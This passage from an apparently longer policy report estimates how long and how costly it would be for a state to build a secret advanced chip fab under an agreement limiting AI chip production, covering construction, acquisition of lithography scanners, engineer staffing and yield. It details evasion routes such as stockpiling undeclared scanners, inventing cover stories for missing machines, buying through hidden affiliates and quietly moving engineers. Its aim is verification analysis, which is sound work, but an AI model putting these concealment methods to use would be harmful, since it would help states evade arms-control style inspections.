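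The delay from building underground could matter more than the added cost. The Greenbrier shelter took about three years to build and Cheyenne Mountain about five. Iran has said that it began building its underground enrichment plant at Fordow in 2007. Other governments exposed the site in 2009, and Iran started enriching uranium there at the end of 2011. China spent 17 years on an underground plutonium plant near Chongqing before cancelling it, unfinished, in 1984. A fab in a cavern would probably take at least a year longer than one on the surface, because crews have to finish most of the digging before they can start on the cleanroom.

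Secrecy would also limit the number of workers. According to Exyte, building a large fab takes 30 million to 40 million hours of work. Scaling this down by the same two methods as the cost gives 4 million to 11 million hours for the smaller line. At 2,000 hours each per year, 2,000 workers would need between one and almost three years. If the government could find only 1,000 people it trusted, they would need twice as long.

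An existing industrial site might already have roads, a grid connection and a water supply, which could save several months. But a building designed for other work may have a floor that vibrates too much or ceilings that are too low, and replacing the floor could take longer than the time saved. The upper figures in the table allow for this and for a smaller workforce. These figures are judgements, because there is no public record of what it costs to secretly convert an ordinary factory into an advanced fab.

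## Obtaining the machines

Machines account for 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced fab, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's 2025 testimony to a US House committee. In Exyte's example, a fab that costs more than $20 billion has 2,000 machines worth roughly $15 billion, or about $7.5 million each. At that average, the 240 machines in a 7 nm line with 5,000 wafer starts a month would cost $1.8 billion, and the 90 machines in a line with 1,000 wafer starts a month would cost about $700 million. A 5 nm line with 5,000 wafer starts a month would cost about $300 million more than the 7 nm line because of its two EUV scanners.

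A government could afford these sums, but it might struggle to find a seller. Five companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan hold 80 to 85 percent of the market, and they have almost no competitors for the most advanced machines.

### Prices and delivery times

| Machine | Price of one | Order to delivery | Installation and qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | $150–400 million | 12–24 months | 6–12 months |
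| Immersion scanner | $55–90 million | 12–18 months | 3–6 months |
| Dry DUV scanner | $10–30 million | 6–18 months | 2–4 months |
| Etching, deposition and most others | $2–10 million | 6–12 months | 1–4 months |

Qualification means running test wafers until the machine gives the same result every time. The times in the table and the prices in its last two rows are rough estimates, because makers rarely publish these figures.

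Scanner prices are better known. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) gives about $250 million for an EUV machine. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, gives a wider range. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* gives close to $90 million for an immersion scanner.

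ASML builds these machines in small numbers. It makes about 70 EUV scanners a year, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, and Samsung recently ordered around 20 for a single fab. Hartware's *China startet Serienfertigung eigener DUV-Lithographiesysteme* (2026) reports that ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025.

Installation can be quick when the maker helps. Rapidus received its first EUV scanner in December 2024 and made a first exposure with it in April 2025, though reliable production comes well after that step. If a state ordered an immersion scanner when construction began, the machine could be ready in 15 to 24 months. A secret building would take two to three years, so ordinary delivery times would not delay the project, but having to obtain the machines in secret would.

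### Stockpiling before an agreement

A state that expects an agreement can buy machines while sales are still legal and leave some out of its declaration. Chinese companies have shown how fast a country can buy ahead of restrictions. The United States tightened its export controls in October 2022, but the Dutch government did not restrict exports of some immersion scanners until September 2024. The American Enterprise Institute describes the gap as a two-year window for stockpiling.

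The best figures come from *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which obtained sales data from the five big toolmakers. Chinese customers bought 26 percent of ASML's immersion scanners in 2022, 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. After the Dutch government restricted newer models, they nearly tripled their orders for the older NXT:1980i, which most Chinese fabs could still buy and which can also make 7 nm chips.

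McGuire puts the 2024 purchases at 90 immersion scanners, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. The American Enterprise Institute values them at $5 billion to $7 billion and estimates that they could support several million 7 nm wafers a year if they ran nonstop. At 75,000 exposures a month each and 50 exposures per wafer, they could process about 1.6 million wafers a year, or 135,000 a month, which is three times SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at the end of 2025.

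A secret 7 nm line with 5,000 wafer starts a month needs four immersion scanners, less than 5 percent of what China bought in a single year. But inspectors with access to ASML's delivery records could look for each machine, and the state would have to explain why four were missing. It might say that a fire had destroyed them or that engineers had taken them apart for spares.

The stockpile would also need the line's other machines, about 80 kinds in all, and enough spare parts for several years. Stored machines need clean, dry conditions, and their seals and electronics age. If everything was in storage when the building was finished, installing and qualifying the machines would take another 6 to 12 months.

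### Diversion from declared fabs

A state could also take machines from fabs that inspectors already know about. At SMIC's linked buildings, a restricted production line can use machines next door without anyone moving them. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes other ways around the rules. A buyer can have machines delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab. Pengjin, a company that was free to import most equipment, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a restricted maker of advanced chips.

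According to McGuire, SMIC describes several of its newer fabs as 28 nm projects, but evidence suggests that the fabs are working on much finer processes. In these cases the foreign seller usually knows which building the machines are going to but cannot easily tell what the buyer makes there.

Moving a scanner to a hidden site is difficult. An EUV scanner weighs 180 tons, and shipping one takes three Boeing 747s. An immersion scanner is smaller, but engineers still have to dismantle it, move it without jolting it, then realign and requalify it. The manufacturer's staff normally do much of this work, and without them a move might take 6 to 15 months.

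The move could also attract attention. Patel and colleagues say that all advanced machines send some detailed information to their makers' support staff. A fab can cut the connection, but the lost contact would give inspectors a reason to visit. The fab's output would also fall unless it had spare machines.

Diverting existing machines could save time after the move compared with buying new ones, because the state's engineers would already know how each machine behaves and which settings work for their process.

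### Buying through third parties

Huawei's network of fabs is the largest publicly known example of a restricted company obtaining machines through others. The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, which requires American companies to get a licence before supplying it. Patel and colleagues estimate that fabs linked to Huawei spent $7.3 billion on foreign machines in 2024, more than half of it with American companies. The network had bought almost nothing in 2022, but by 2024 it was the world's fourth-largest buyer. Its 2024 spending would have paid for the machines in four secret 7 nm lines, each with 5,000 wafer starts a month.

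The network relies partly on ownership that is hard to see. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, one investment company owned by the city of Shenzhen controls three fab companies, PXW, SwaySure and PST, and the toolmaker SiCarrier. The committee says Huawei directs fabs that appear independent. SwaySure and PST were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five big toolmakers from 2022 to 2024, and the United States did not restrict them until December 2024.

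New companies can buy machines for months or years before regulators list them. The committee found that in 2023 and 2024, the American toolmaker Lam Research's sales to listed Chinese companies fell by $900 million, while its sales to companies not listed until later rose by $2 billion. Listing did not stop all sales. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates, and American officials approved 110 and refused 22. The committee did not accuse the toolmakers of breaking the law.

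Most of the sellers in these cases were delivering openly to customers they were allowed to supply. An agreement requiring toolmakers to report every sale would make the same purchases much riskier.

Second-hand machines are a less visible source. Reuters found older ASML lithography equipment in Chinese online auctions as recently as October 2025, and reported that chains of intermediary companies sometimes hide the final buyer. A state could also smuggle in a scanner in parts, though the American Enterprise Institute notes that assembling one this way is far harder and slower than buying it whole.

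A patient buyer might obtain immersion scanners in two to four years. The same approach is unrealistic for EUV scanners, which are too few and too closely watched. ASML told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV scanner to a customer in China.

### Servicing and spare parts

Foreign machines still need maintenance from their makers after delivery. A scanner's laser parts wear out, its optics slowly get dirty and its moving stages drift out of alignment. ASML's engineers do much of the repair work, and the company earned €5.62 billion from service and upgrades in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. ASML has a repair centre in Beijing.

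American officials have tried to use this dependence. Fortune (2024) reported that they were pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing some machines in China. Current rules let ASML do basic maintenance there but not major upgrades, according to Tom's Hardware. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban service as well as sales to five leading Chinese companies (bin.ua, *Конкурент ASML*). A House committee approved it in April 2026.

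CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) claims that a ban on servicing China's immersion scanners would significantly degrade them within a year. Its only evidence is a statement by one unnamed expert that the machines need ASML's maintenance about every six months. At that interval, a scanner would miss two services in a year. The article does not show how many scanners would then stop working, or how much slower and less accurate the rest would become.

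McGuire also thinks that China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML. TrendForce (2025) relayed a report that Chinese engineers had damaged an ASML DUV machine while taking it apart and had to ask ASML for help. If true, the report suggests that they could not yet repair everything themselves, but it relies on unnamed sources and describes only one machine.

However, a fab can apparently run American etching, deposition and measuring machines for years after the makers' American staff leave. American toolmakers stopped servicing China's advanced fabs after the controls of October 2022, yet SMIC's most advanced fab kept running, and McGuire says it expanded and its yield improved. But Dutch and Japanese companies continued to help the fab, and foreign subsidiaries of American companies could still supply some equipment until the rules tightened in December 2024. Nobody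 has yet cut off a large group of modern scanners from all outside support.

A complete ban could plausibly cause serious damage to China's commercial chip industry within one or two years. A secret fab would be less vulnerable because it needs so few machines. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts China's DUV imports between 2021 and 2024 at about 180 machines, which roughly matches the other counts of immersion scanners. If half of the remaining scanners failed each year without service, 45 would still work after two years, over ten times as many as the secret line needs.

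The state could also keep four extra scanners for parts, at a cost of $200 million to $400 million. These might provide enough parts for a short production run. But reaching a good yield before the run began could take a year or more, and the scanners would be wearing out during that time.

### Home-made machines

China has made more progress on other chipmaking machines than on scanners. Chinese toolmakers had 14 percent of their home market in 2023, up from 6 percent in 2020, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese fabs often place a domestic machine beside a foreign one and run the same experiments on both, so that the domestic toolmaker can learn from the differences.

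McGuire estimated that, as of late 2025, China could reach only 90 nm, a very old technology, using domestic equipment. Materials are also a problem, since Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the photoresist used with DUV scanners, according to the AI Futures Project.

The gap has narrowed since then. In July 2026, several outlets reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started producing immersion scanners. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) names Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group as the company leading the work, while Hartware names Yuliangsheng, a subsidiary of SiCarrier. The manufacturer plans to build five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, and to deliver the first ones to SMIC, the foundry Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

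Whether these scanners can make AI chips is unknown. The manufacturer has not published their speed, reliability or overlay (how accurately they place one pattern on top of another). Overlay matters most at 7 nm, where many layers need several exposures. According to bin.ua, the machines are slower and less well built than ASML's, some critical parts come from Japan, and qualification could take many months.

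Even a mediocre domestic scanner would be useful to a cheater because ASML would have no record of it. Inspectors would instead have to count scanners at the Chinese factory that makes them. The scanners' Japanese parts would leave a trail until China could make those too.

### The Shenzhen prototype

China's attempt to copy the EUV scanner is the closest public precedent for secretly building the hardest machine in a fab. Reuters revealed the project in December 2025, relying mainly on two people who knew about it. A team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

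Former ASML engineers built the machine by reverse-engineering ASML's designs. The recruits included recently retired engineers born in China, who had sensitive knowledge and fewer professional constraints. One received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside, he recognised former colleagues who also used false names. Nobody outside was supposed to know what they were building or that they were there.

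Government documents show that the wider recruitment drive, which began in 2019, offered bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000 and help buying a home. One recruit was Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology. His team at a state institute in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Reuters's sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

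Parts came from older ASML machines, second-hand markets and, according to two sources, restricted Nikon and Canon equipment. About 100 recent graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and try to put them back together. A camera above each desk records the work, and anyone who succeeds gets a bonus. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and institutes with thousands of engineers, but keeps its teams apart. Many of its chip staff sleep at work during the week.

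The engineers failed to make the prototype as compact as ASML's machine, which is about the size of a school bus, so they built one that fills almost an entire factory floor. Their main difficulty is the optics. ASML's mirrors come from the German company Zeiss and take months to make. An institute in Changchun brought EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of improvement.

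The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028. People close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. CNAS warns that Beijing has exaggerated equipment breakthroughs before, although this news came from a leak, not a government announcement.

Little public evidence of a finished scanner has appeared since. In October 2026, Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing its own EUV equipment but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Around the same time, the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex displayed a 15-watt light source. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this with the 125 to 150 watts of early versions of an ASML production scanner, which was still too low for high-volume work. The start-up also probably measured its output before the mirrors had absorbed some of the light,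 which gives a higher reading. It expects commercialising the source to take another three to five years.

### How long copying could take

ASML's own history is the obvious guide to how long a copy would take. The AI Futures Project and The Substrate, another publication, used it in June 2026 to calculate base rates, or simple forecasts from past experience. Each forecast has the form

Chinese date = Chinese starting date + time the same progress took elsewhere

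They applied it in two ways. The industry method starts from the date China began developing a technology and adds the time the world industry took to bring it into commercial production. The product method uses the ASML machine that is most like China's latest one and adds the time ASML and its customers needed from there.

| Goal | Method | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm | Industry | 2002 + 30 years = 2032 | 2011 + 27 years = 2038 |
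| Immersion DUV for 7 nm | Product | 2025 + 8 years = 2033 | 2025 + 11 years = 2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm | Industry | 2015 + 23 years = 2038 | 2021 + 23 years = 2044 |
| EUV for 5 nm | Product | 2025 + 12 years = 2037 | 2025 + 14 years = 2039 |

For example, the product method treats the 2025 Shenzhen prototype as equal to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years after those machines. The forecast for immersion DUV uses Yuliangsheng's 28 nm prototype, which the group compares with ASML's 2007 machines.

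One company's history is a very small sample, and the starting dates are open to argument. The group also lists reasons to expect faster progress. Chinese engineers know which approach works, so they don't have to repeat ASML's mistakes, such as its early attempt to produce EUV light from xenon. They can hire ASML's former staff, steal its documents and study its machines. They also have better software, and their government is funding the work without waiting for customers. The third round of China's national chip fund has $48 billion, and lithography is among its targets.

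Other differences could slow China down. ASML developed EUV with the world's best optics supplier and the world's three leading chipmakers. Chinese suppliers have less experience, and Chinese fabs have been reluctant to risk their wafers on domestic scanners while they could use ASML's. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University quoted in the Korea Herald, points out that Nikon and Canon never mastered EUV despite their long experience in lithography.

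News of the Shanghai scanners came a month after the forecast, which was for scanners in large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips. Five machines of unknown quality do not meet that standard, so ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) goes too far in presenting the news as an embarrassment for the forecasters. The machines do suggest that the earlier dates are more likely than the later ones, since the forecast cited a 2027 target for mass production.

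Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS are more optimistic about China's immersion scanners. According to TNW, they expect high-volume manufacturing in two to five years but no viable EUV scanner within a decade. They concluded from patents on lasers and light sources that China was about where ASML stood in 2004, 15 years before EUV chips went into mass production. That would put Chinese EUV production at around 2041, within the range of the other forecast.

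A secret fab could use a scanner before it is ready for commercial production. A 5 nm line with 1,000 wafer starts a month and 15 EUV exposures per wafer would need only 30 exposures an hour over 500 working hours a month. In early 2015, TSMC exposed 1,022 wafers in 24 hours on an ASML machine, or about 43 an hour. TSMC reached this rate seven to nine years after the demonstration machines, so the product method would give China a usable scanner between 2032 and 2034. This estimate is optimistic because TSMC's figure came from one good day and the machine had Zeiss optics.

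### The time for each source

The next table gives the time until a small line's scanners are ready for production wafers. The figures are judgements based on the cases above. The figures for home-made scanners apply to China and count from late 2026.

| Source | Time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | 6–12 months, after 1–2 years of buying before the agreement | Makers' delivery records |
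| Diversion from declared fabs | 6–15 months | Missing machines, moving without the maker's help |
| Third parties, immersion only | 2–4 years | Reported sales, few sellers |
| Home-made immersion, 28 nm | 1–4 years | Reliability, Japanese parts |
| Home-made immersion, 7 nm | 4–12 years | Overlay |
| Home-made EUV, 5 nm | 6–18 years | Optics, power of the light source |

A state without China's engineers and suppliers would need much longer to build its own scanners, perhaps 15 to 30 years. The cheapest way to save time is to combine a few diverted immersion scanners with mostly domestic machines for etching and deposition. This would avoid the longest delay and leave only a handful of missing foreign machines for inspectors to notice. The production line could start only when its last essential machine was ready, and that might well be a measuring tool rather than a scanner.

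## Finding and keeping the engineers

Once a secret fab had its machines, engineers would still have to make hundreds of process steps work together. The fab would need several hundred people to do this and keep it running, and the most useful ones would already have jobs in fabs that inspectors know about.

### What process engineers do

A process engineer looks after one or more steps, such as etching a particular layer. Each step has a recipe of settings, such as temperature, pressure, gas flow and time, which the engineer adjusts until the result is the same across each wafer and from one wafer to the next. Small errors add up over a long process. If each of 1,000 steps ruins one die in 1,000, only 37 percent of the dies survive, compared with 90 percent if each step ruins one in 10,000.

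The steps also affect one another. If a film is slightly too thick, the etching machine may not cut all the way through it, but a longer etch may damage the layer below. A process with 1,000 steps has almost 500,000 pairs of steps, so nobody can test every combination. Integration engineers oversee the whole sequence and decide what to change when two steps conflict.

Even the masks need this kind of work. Light spreads as it passes through a mask and distorts the printed shapes, so engineers alter the shapes on the mask to compensate. *VPEvolve* (2026), a paper on automating this correction, explains that engineers develop a separate recipe for each node and layer.

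Engineers also have to trace faults in finished dies back to their causes. Suppose dies near the edge of some wafers keep failing the final test. An engineer looks up which machines processed those wafers and finds that they all went through the same one of four etching machines. The engineer then checks its maintenance log and sees that a technician replaced a worn part just before the failures began. To confirm the cause, the engineer sends half of a new batch through that machine and half through another. But wafers take about three months to finish, so the machine may have spoiled weeks of production before anyone saw a bad die.

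If a line has only one machine of each kind, every wafer goes through the same machines, so engineers couldn't trace a fault by comparing wafers from different machines. They would have to compare wafers made at different times, or change one step at a time and wait for the result.

Engineers in a large fab have to keep machines matched so that a wafer gets the same treatment from any of them. Machines of the same model differ slightly, and each one drifts as its parts wear. A small secret line would have fewer machines to match, but they would still differ from those in the declared fab where the state had developed its process, so engineers would have to retune the copied recipes.

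### Why documents are not enough

Grunewald and Phenicie distinguish explicit knowledge, which a state can license, reverse-engineer or steal, from tacit knowledge, which people gain through years of experience. A recipe is explicit knowledge. It lists the settings that worked on one machine, but usually not the settings that failed or which of a dozen adjustments to try first when results start to drift.

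Formal education doesn't replace this experience either. In *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, Karsten and Koslosky (2026) cite a government survey in which companies said engineers new to the industry typically need one to two years of extra training. EMSNow's *China’s Chips Manhattan Project And The Semiconductor Skills Race*, a reposted commentary, argues that nobody can train a yield engineer in six months, because the skill comes from repeated failures under production pressure.

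However, a state with a declared fab could copy its records as well as its recipes. Chipmaking machines report their alarms, settings and measurements in a standard format, so these records show in detail what went wrong and what the engineers did about it. Those engineers could also explain the records to newcomers. A state with only stolen files would be in a much weaker position.

### How many people a small fab needs

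TSMC's Arizona site is a starting point for estimating staffing. TSMC says its first fab there has a capacity of more than 20,000 wafers a month. According to Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025), the site had 3,000 employees with one fab in production, and TSMC expects it to have 6,000 when it has three.

TSMC therefore expects to run three times as many fabs with twice as many people. If the fabs are of similar size, the number of staff grows as capacity to the power of 0.63, because 3^0.63 is 2:

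staff = 3,000 × (wafer starts per month ÷ 20,000)^0.63

A line with 1,000 wafer starts a month would need about 450 people, and one with 5,000 would need about 1,250. If staff fell in proportion to output, the smaller line would need only 150 and the larger 750. They need more because even a tiny line must have someone who understands each of its roughly 80 kinds of machine, and because crews have to cover nights and weekends. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people.

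The formula could overestimate the staff needed, since some of the 3,000 were probably preparing for the second fab. Tom's Hardware, citing the New York Times, gives an earlier figure of 2,200. With that figure, the formula gives about 140 and 620 people. But a staff of 140 would include only about 55 engineers for 80 kinds of machine, which seems too few.

Karsten and Koslosky report that scientists and engineers make up 39 percent of the American fab workforce and that technicians fill nearly half of foundry jobs. The table applies these shares to the two lines. The split of the engineers into three groups is a judgement.

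| Role | 1,000 wafer starts a month | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Process engineers | 80 | 220 |
| Equipment engineers | 50 | 150 |
| Integration and yield engineers | 45 | 120 |
| Technicians and operators | 220 | 610 |
| Managers and support | 55 | 150 |
| Total | 450 | 1,250 |
| Construction workers, for two years | 350–1,550 | 1,000–2,750 |

The construction figures come from Exyte's estimate of working hours for a large fab, scaled down in the same two ways as the building's cost. TSMC had nearly 10,000 construction workers on its Arizona site each day.

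These figures are for a 7 or 5 nm line that uses a process from another fab. A 28 nm line has about a quarter fewer kinds of machine and might need a quarter fewer people. Packaging and memory production would need their own staff, and a state that had to develop its own process would need many more engineers.

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle to finding and keeping engineers. Assuming each person costs $100,000 a year, including housing and security, the payroll would be about $45 million a year for the smaller line and $125 million for the larger.

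### TSMC's engineers in Arizona

Although TSMC had money, a working process and the legal right to hire anyone it liked, it had to bring much of its Arizona workforce from Taiwan. eeNews Europe reported that the company originally planned to train a core of 600 people in Taiwan for a year, half of them existing employees and half new recruits.

The plan soon grew. By 2022, about 600 trainees were spending 12 to 18 months at TSMC's plant in Tainan, and about 300 Taiwanese employees were preparing to move to Arizona, according to AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022). Many of the Americans had just left university. They said that errors in the English versions of TSMC's systems sometimes made their tasks hard to learn, even with experienced colleagues nearby. About half of the Arizona plant's later workforce of 2,200 came from Taiwan.

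Arizona already had chip fabs, but World Journal's *台積建學徒制、加速培訓訓練模式 打造美人才供應鏈* reports that TSMC relied mainly on Taiwanese engineers at first because local workers' experience was mostly in older kinds of chipmaking. That can't be the whole explanation, since Intel makes advanced processors in Arizona. Intel's process differs from TSMC's, though, so some of what its engineers know would not transfer.

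The Arizona fab's delay is weaker evidence of a shortage of process engineers, because TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed it on a lack of people who could install equipment (Shilov, 2023, *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*).

The transfer eventually worked. Kommersant's *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США*, citing Reuters, quotes TSMC's finance chief as saying that the Arizona fab's yield is no worse than that of its flagship in Taiwan. So a company can move its skills to a new site within a few years if it moves enough of its people. It may have to repeat the transfer for each new process. Sohail reported in December 2025 that TSMC was sending Arizona engineers to Taiwan again, this time to learn 3 nm and 2 nm production.

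A secret fab would also have to keep many of its engineers for longer than TSMC's postings to Arizona last. More than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers went there for three years and are now close to the end of their contracts, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026). Some of the Americans in Tainan felt burned out because they lived in company housing and travelled on company buses, although TSMC paid for them to go home every six months. Engineers at a secret site would probably have less freedom, and a government couldn't safely let them quit and work elsewhere.

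### Liang Mong Song at SMIC

Liang Mong Song's career suggests how much one experienced person can contribute. According to VietTimes' *Lương Mạnh Tùng*, he joined TSMC in 1992 and led a unit that developed methods for lithography, etching, deposition, polishing and copper wiring. That work gave him experience of most of the chipmaking process. He later became a research executive at Samsung and moved to SMIC as co-chief executive in 2017.

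In December 2020, Liang threatened to resign when SMIC brought back another former executive as vice chairman. In his letter, published in translation in Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*, he wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had completed five generations of development, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in about three years, and that an average company would take more than ten.

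Liang had an obvious reason to stress his achievements in that letter, and finishing development is not the same as producing chips in volume. At the time, China made only a small number of chips at 14 nm, as Khan noted in January 2021. SMIC reached volume production at 7 nm in 2023, six years after Liang arrived. TSMC took about seven years, from 2011 to 2018, to move from volume production at 28 nm to volume production at 7 nm, and it had no one to copy.

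Still, SMIC did much better than outsiders expected. Caixin Global (2020) reported that analysts thought SMIC would almost certainly fall back on older technology after the United States restricted its supplies. Liang withdrew his resignation and stayed.

Liang's contribution is hard to separate from SMIC's other advantages. The company had foreign machines and state support, and its founder had hired a team of TSMC engineers in 2000, according to Verdict. Liang's record is good evidence that an expert leader can speed up a large organisation that already makes chips. Such a leader would have much less to work with at a new fab with a few hundred employees.

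### Fujian Jinhua

Money and stolen designs do not seem to have been enough for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company founded in 2016 to make DRAM. The Fab's *Fujian Jinhua*, a chapter of an online book about the chip industry, describes how the company planned to raise about $5.65 billion and hired the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC to develop a 32 nm process. UMC recruited managers and engineers from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary. One of them opened nearly 900 sensitive files in his last days at the subsidiary and copied some to a USB stick.

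American prosecutors alleged that UMC used Micron's secrets to develop the process and then trained Jinhua's engineers to run it. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 to receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret. A judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024 because prosecutors had not shown that its leaders were part of the theft.

Jinhua had most of its machines by mid-2018 and planned to increase production in early 2019. On 30 October 2018, the United States put Jinhua on the Entity List. American toolmakers stopped deliveries within two days, and their service engineers stopped coming. UMC withdrew its own engineers a few days later, and the project stalled.

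Export controls were clearly the immediate cause of Jinhua's failure. They took effect before production began in earnest, so nobody found out whether its staff could have reached a good yield. The case is therefore poor evidence that a lack of skill stops a well-funded fab.

Jinhua's case does show that a fab is fragile when its experts work for another company. SMIC's most advanced fab survived the loss of its American service staff partly because it had its own engineers and a process that already worked. Jinhua reorganised around Chinese and other non-American machines and reported modest yields at 19 nm more than five years after it had planned to start.

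Before the controls, the partners had allowed almost three years to go from their agreement to rising production, even with UMC's engineers, Micron's veterans and, allegedly, Micron's files.

### Could the experts leave unnoticed?

China may now have so many engineers that a small secret fab would need only a small share of them. According to a commentary in EMSNow, the country awarded about 43,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, slightly more than the United States, and runs many fabs at older and mid-range nodes. The commentary also argues that China's EUV project needed only hundreds of people who understood how such machines behave in production.

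Doctorates are a weak measure because new graduates still have to learn to run a process. EMSNow itself lists yield at the most advanced nodes as one of China's remaining gaps. Plans for new production are more relevant. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) describes plans to increase China's output of relatively advanced chips from under 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, to 100,000 within one to two years. The starting figure is far below SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's capacity, perhaps because the fabs were running below capacity or the two sources count different chips.

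At Arizona's staffing levels, the extra 80,000 wafers would take 8,000 to 12,000 people. If China can find that many, it could also find 450 or 1,250 for a secret line. But the extra capacity is only a target, and the new fabs would compete with the secret line for the same experienced engineers. An agreement that limited AI chip production could ease that competition by leaving some of those engineers with less work.

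Only some of the staff would need experience. If half of the engineers needed it, as in TSMC's original plan for Arizona, the smaller line would require about 90 experienced engineers and the larger about 245. If half of the whole staff needed it, the lines would require 225 and 625 experienced people. Paying 245 people bonuses of $700,000 each, the top of the range in China's EUV recruitment drive, would cost about $170 million.

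Liang's team had more than 2,000 engineers in 2020. If a team of that size normally loses 10 percent of its members a year, or 200 people, moving another 90 to a secret fab over two years would raise the annual rate to about 12 percent, which inspectors could easily attribute to chance. Moving 245 would raise it to about 16 percent, and an inspector with staff records would have reason to ask where the engineers had gone. The state could make the change smaller by drawing on several companies, or on retired engineers, as it did for the EUV project in Shenzhen.

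Even a few departures from the same specialty could give the project away. Micron's investigators began examining the files of former employees after a Taiwanese newspaper mentioned in early 2017 that UMC was hiring many of Micron's people. Integration engineers would be the hardest to replace quietly, because each fab has few of them and their absence would affect its work.

A senior expert's absence from public life is a less reliable clue. According to SETN's *梁孟松低調神隱4年？*, Liang has rarely appeared in public in recent years and no longer regularly attends SMIC's results briefings, yet company filings show he is still co-chief executive. Because a name on a payroll proves very little, inspectors would have to interview engineers and check where they worked.

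The declared fab could also train staff for the secret one. It could hire 200 more trainees than it needed, teach them for a year or two on permitted chips and then report that they had left. Technicians are easier to train than engineers, and TSMC's American apprenticeships take 18 to 24 months. A state with a declared fab at the same node could do most of this training during the two to three years of secret construction, so staffing would add little to the total time.

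A state without such a fab would have to recruit engineers abroad or learn on its own. TSMC took more than three years to get from the arrival of its first American trainees in Taiwan to mass production in Arizona, even with hundreds of its own experts helping. An inexperienced state working in secret would probably need at least five years, even at 28 nm.

### AI as a substitute for engineers

AI could reduce the number of experts a secret fab needs, but most of the evidence so far comes from software tests. *VPEvolve* gives a language model process manuals, tools for analysing chip layouts and access to a commercial mask-correction program. The model edits a recipe, runs a trial and stores what it learned for later attempts. Tuning recipes is part of an engineer's job, and it suits AI well because the program can evaluate each attempt without using up a wafer.

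*Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models on ALD process* (2026) tested whether AI agents could tune atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film by exposing the wafer to two gases in turn. The agents proposed new conditions, received the results and tried again. They worked on a computer model of the reactor, so they did not have to deal with unsimulated faults such as a leaking valve or a worn part.

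Another system, *SemiFA* (2026), combines information about defects with data from the machines to suggest causes and write failure reports. The paper notes that academic studies have rarely used machine data, probably because fabs keep it private. A government with a declared fab would have years of such data. It could train its own model on it and run the model inside the secret fab, without sending anything to an outside company.

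Chip companies mainly describe AI as a way to work faster. In the *Semiconductor talent transformation study* (2026), a survey by the consultancy Deloitte and the industry association GSA, 36 percent of leaders named faster decisions as AI's biggest effect on their company's culture. This is of little use for estimating how many engineers a fab could do without if it used AI.

If AI doubled the output of every engineer, the line with 1,000 wafer starts a month would need about 90 fewer of them, cutting its staff from 450 to 360. It would still need the technicians who replace parts and clean the machines. The saving could matter more for secrecy than for cost, because engineers are the staff whose absence inspectors are most likely to notice. AI models are improving quickly, so tests from 2026 may soon understate what they can do, but nobody has yet publicly shown that a small or inexperienced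 team can use one to bring a new fab into production.

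## Raising the yield

A newly finished fab usually makes mostly bad chips, even if its machines work and its engineers are experienced. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) says that manufacturers may have to discard as much as 90 percent of their output early in a chip's life, but less than 10 percent once they have more experience.

Some early flaws come from dust and other particles. Others occur when a step misses its target, for example when a film is too thick or a pattern lands slightly out of place. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing Industry* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) describes missed targets as the more serious problem in a new process, because engineers don't yet understand its settings well. A missed target can ruin the same part of every wafer, so one correction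 may save many dies. Once engineers have made the big corrections, most of the remaining flaws are random and progress slows.

### One learning cycle

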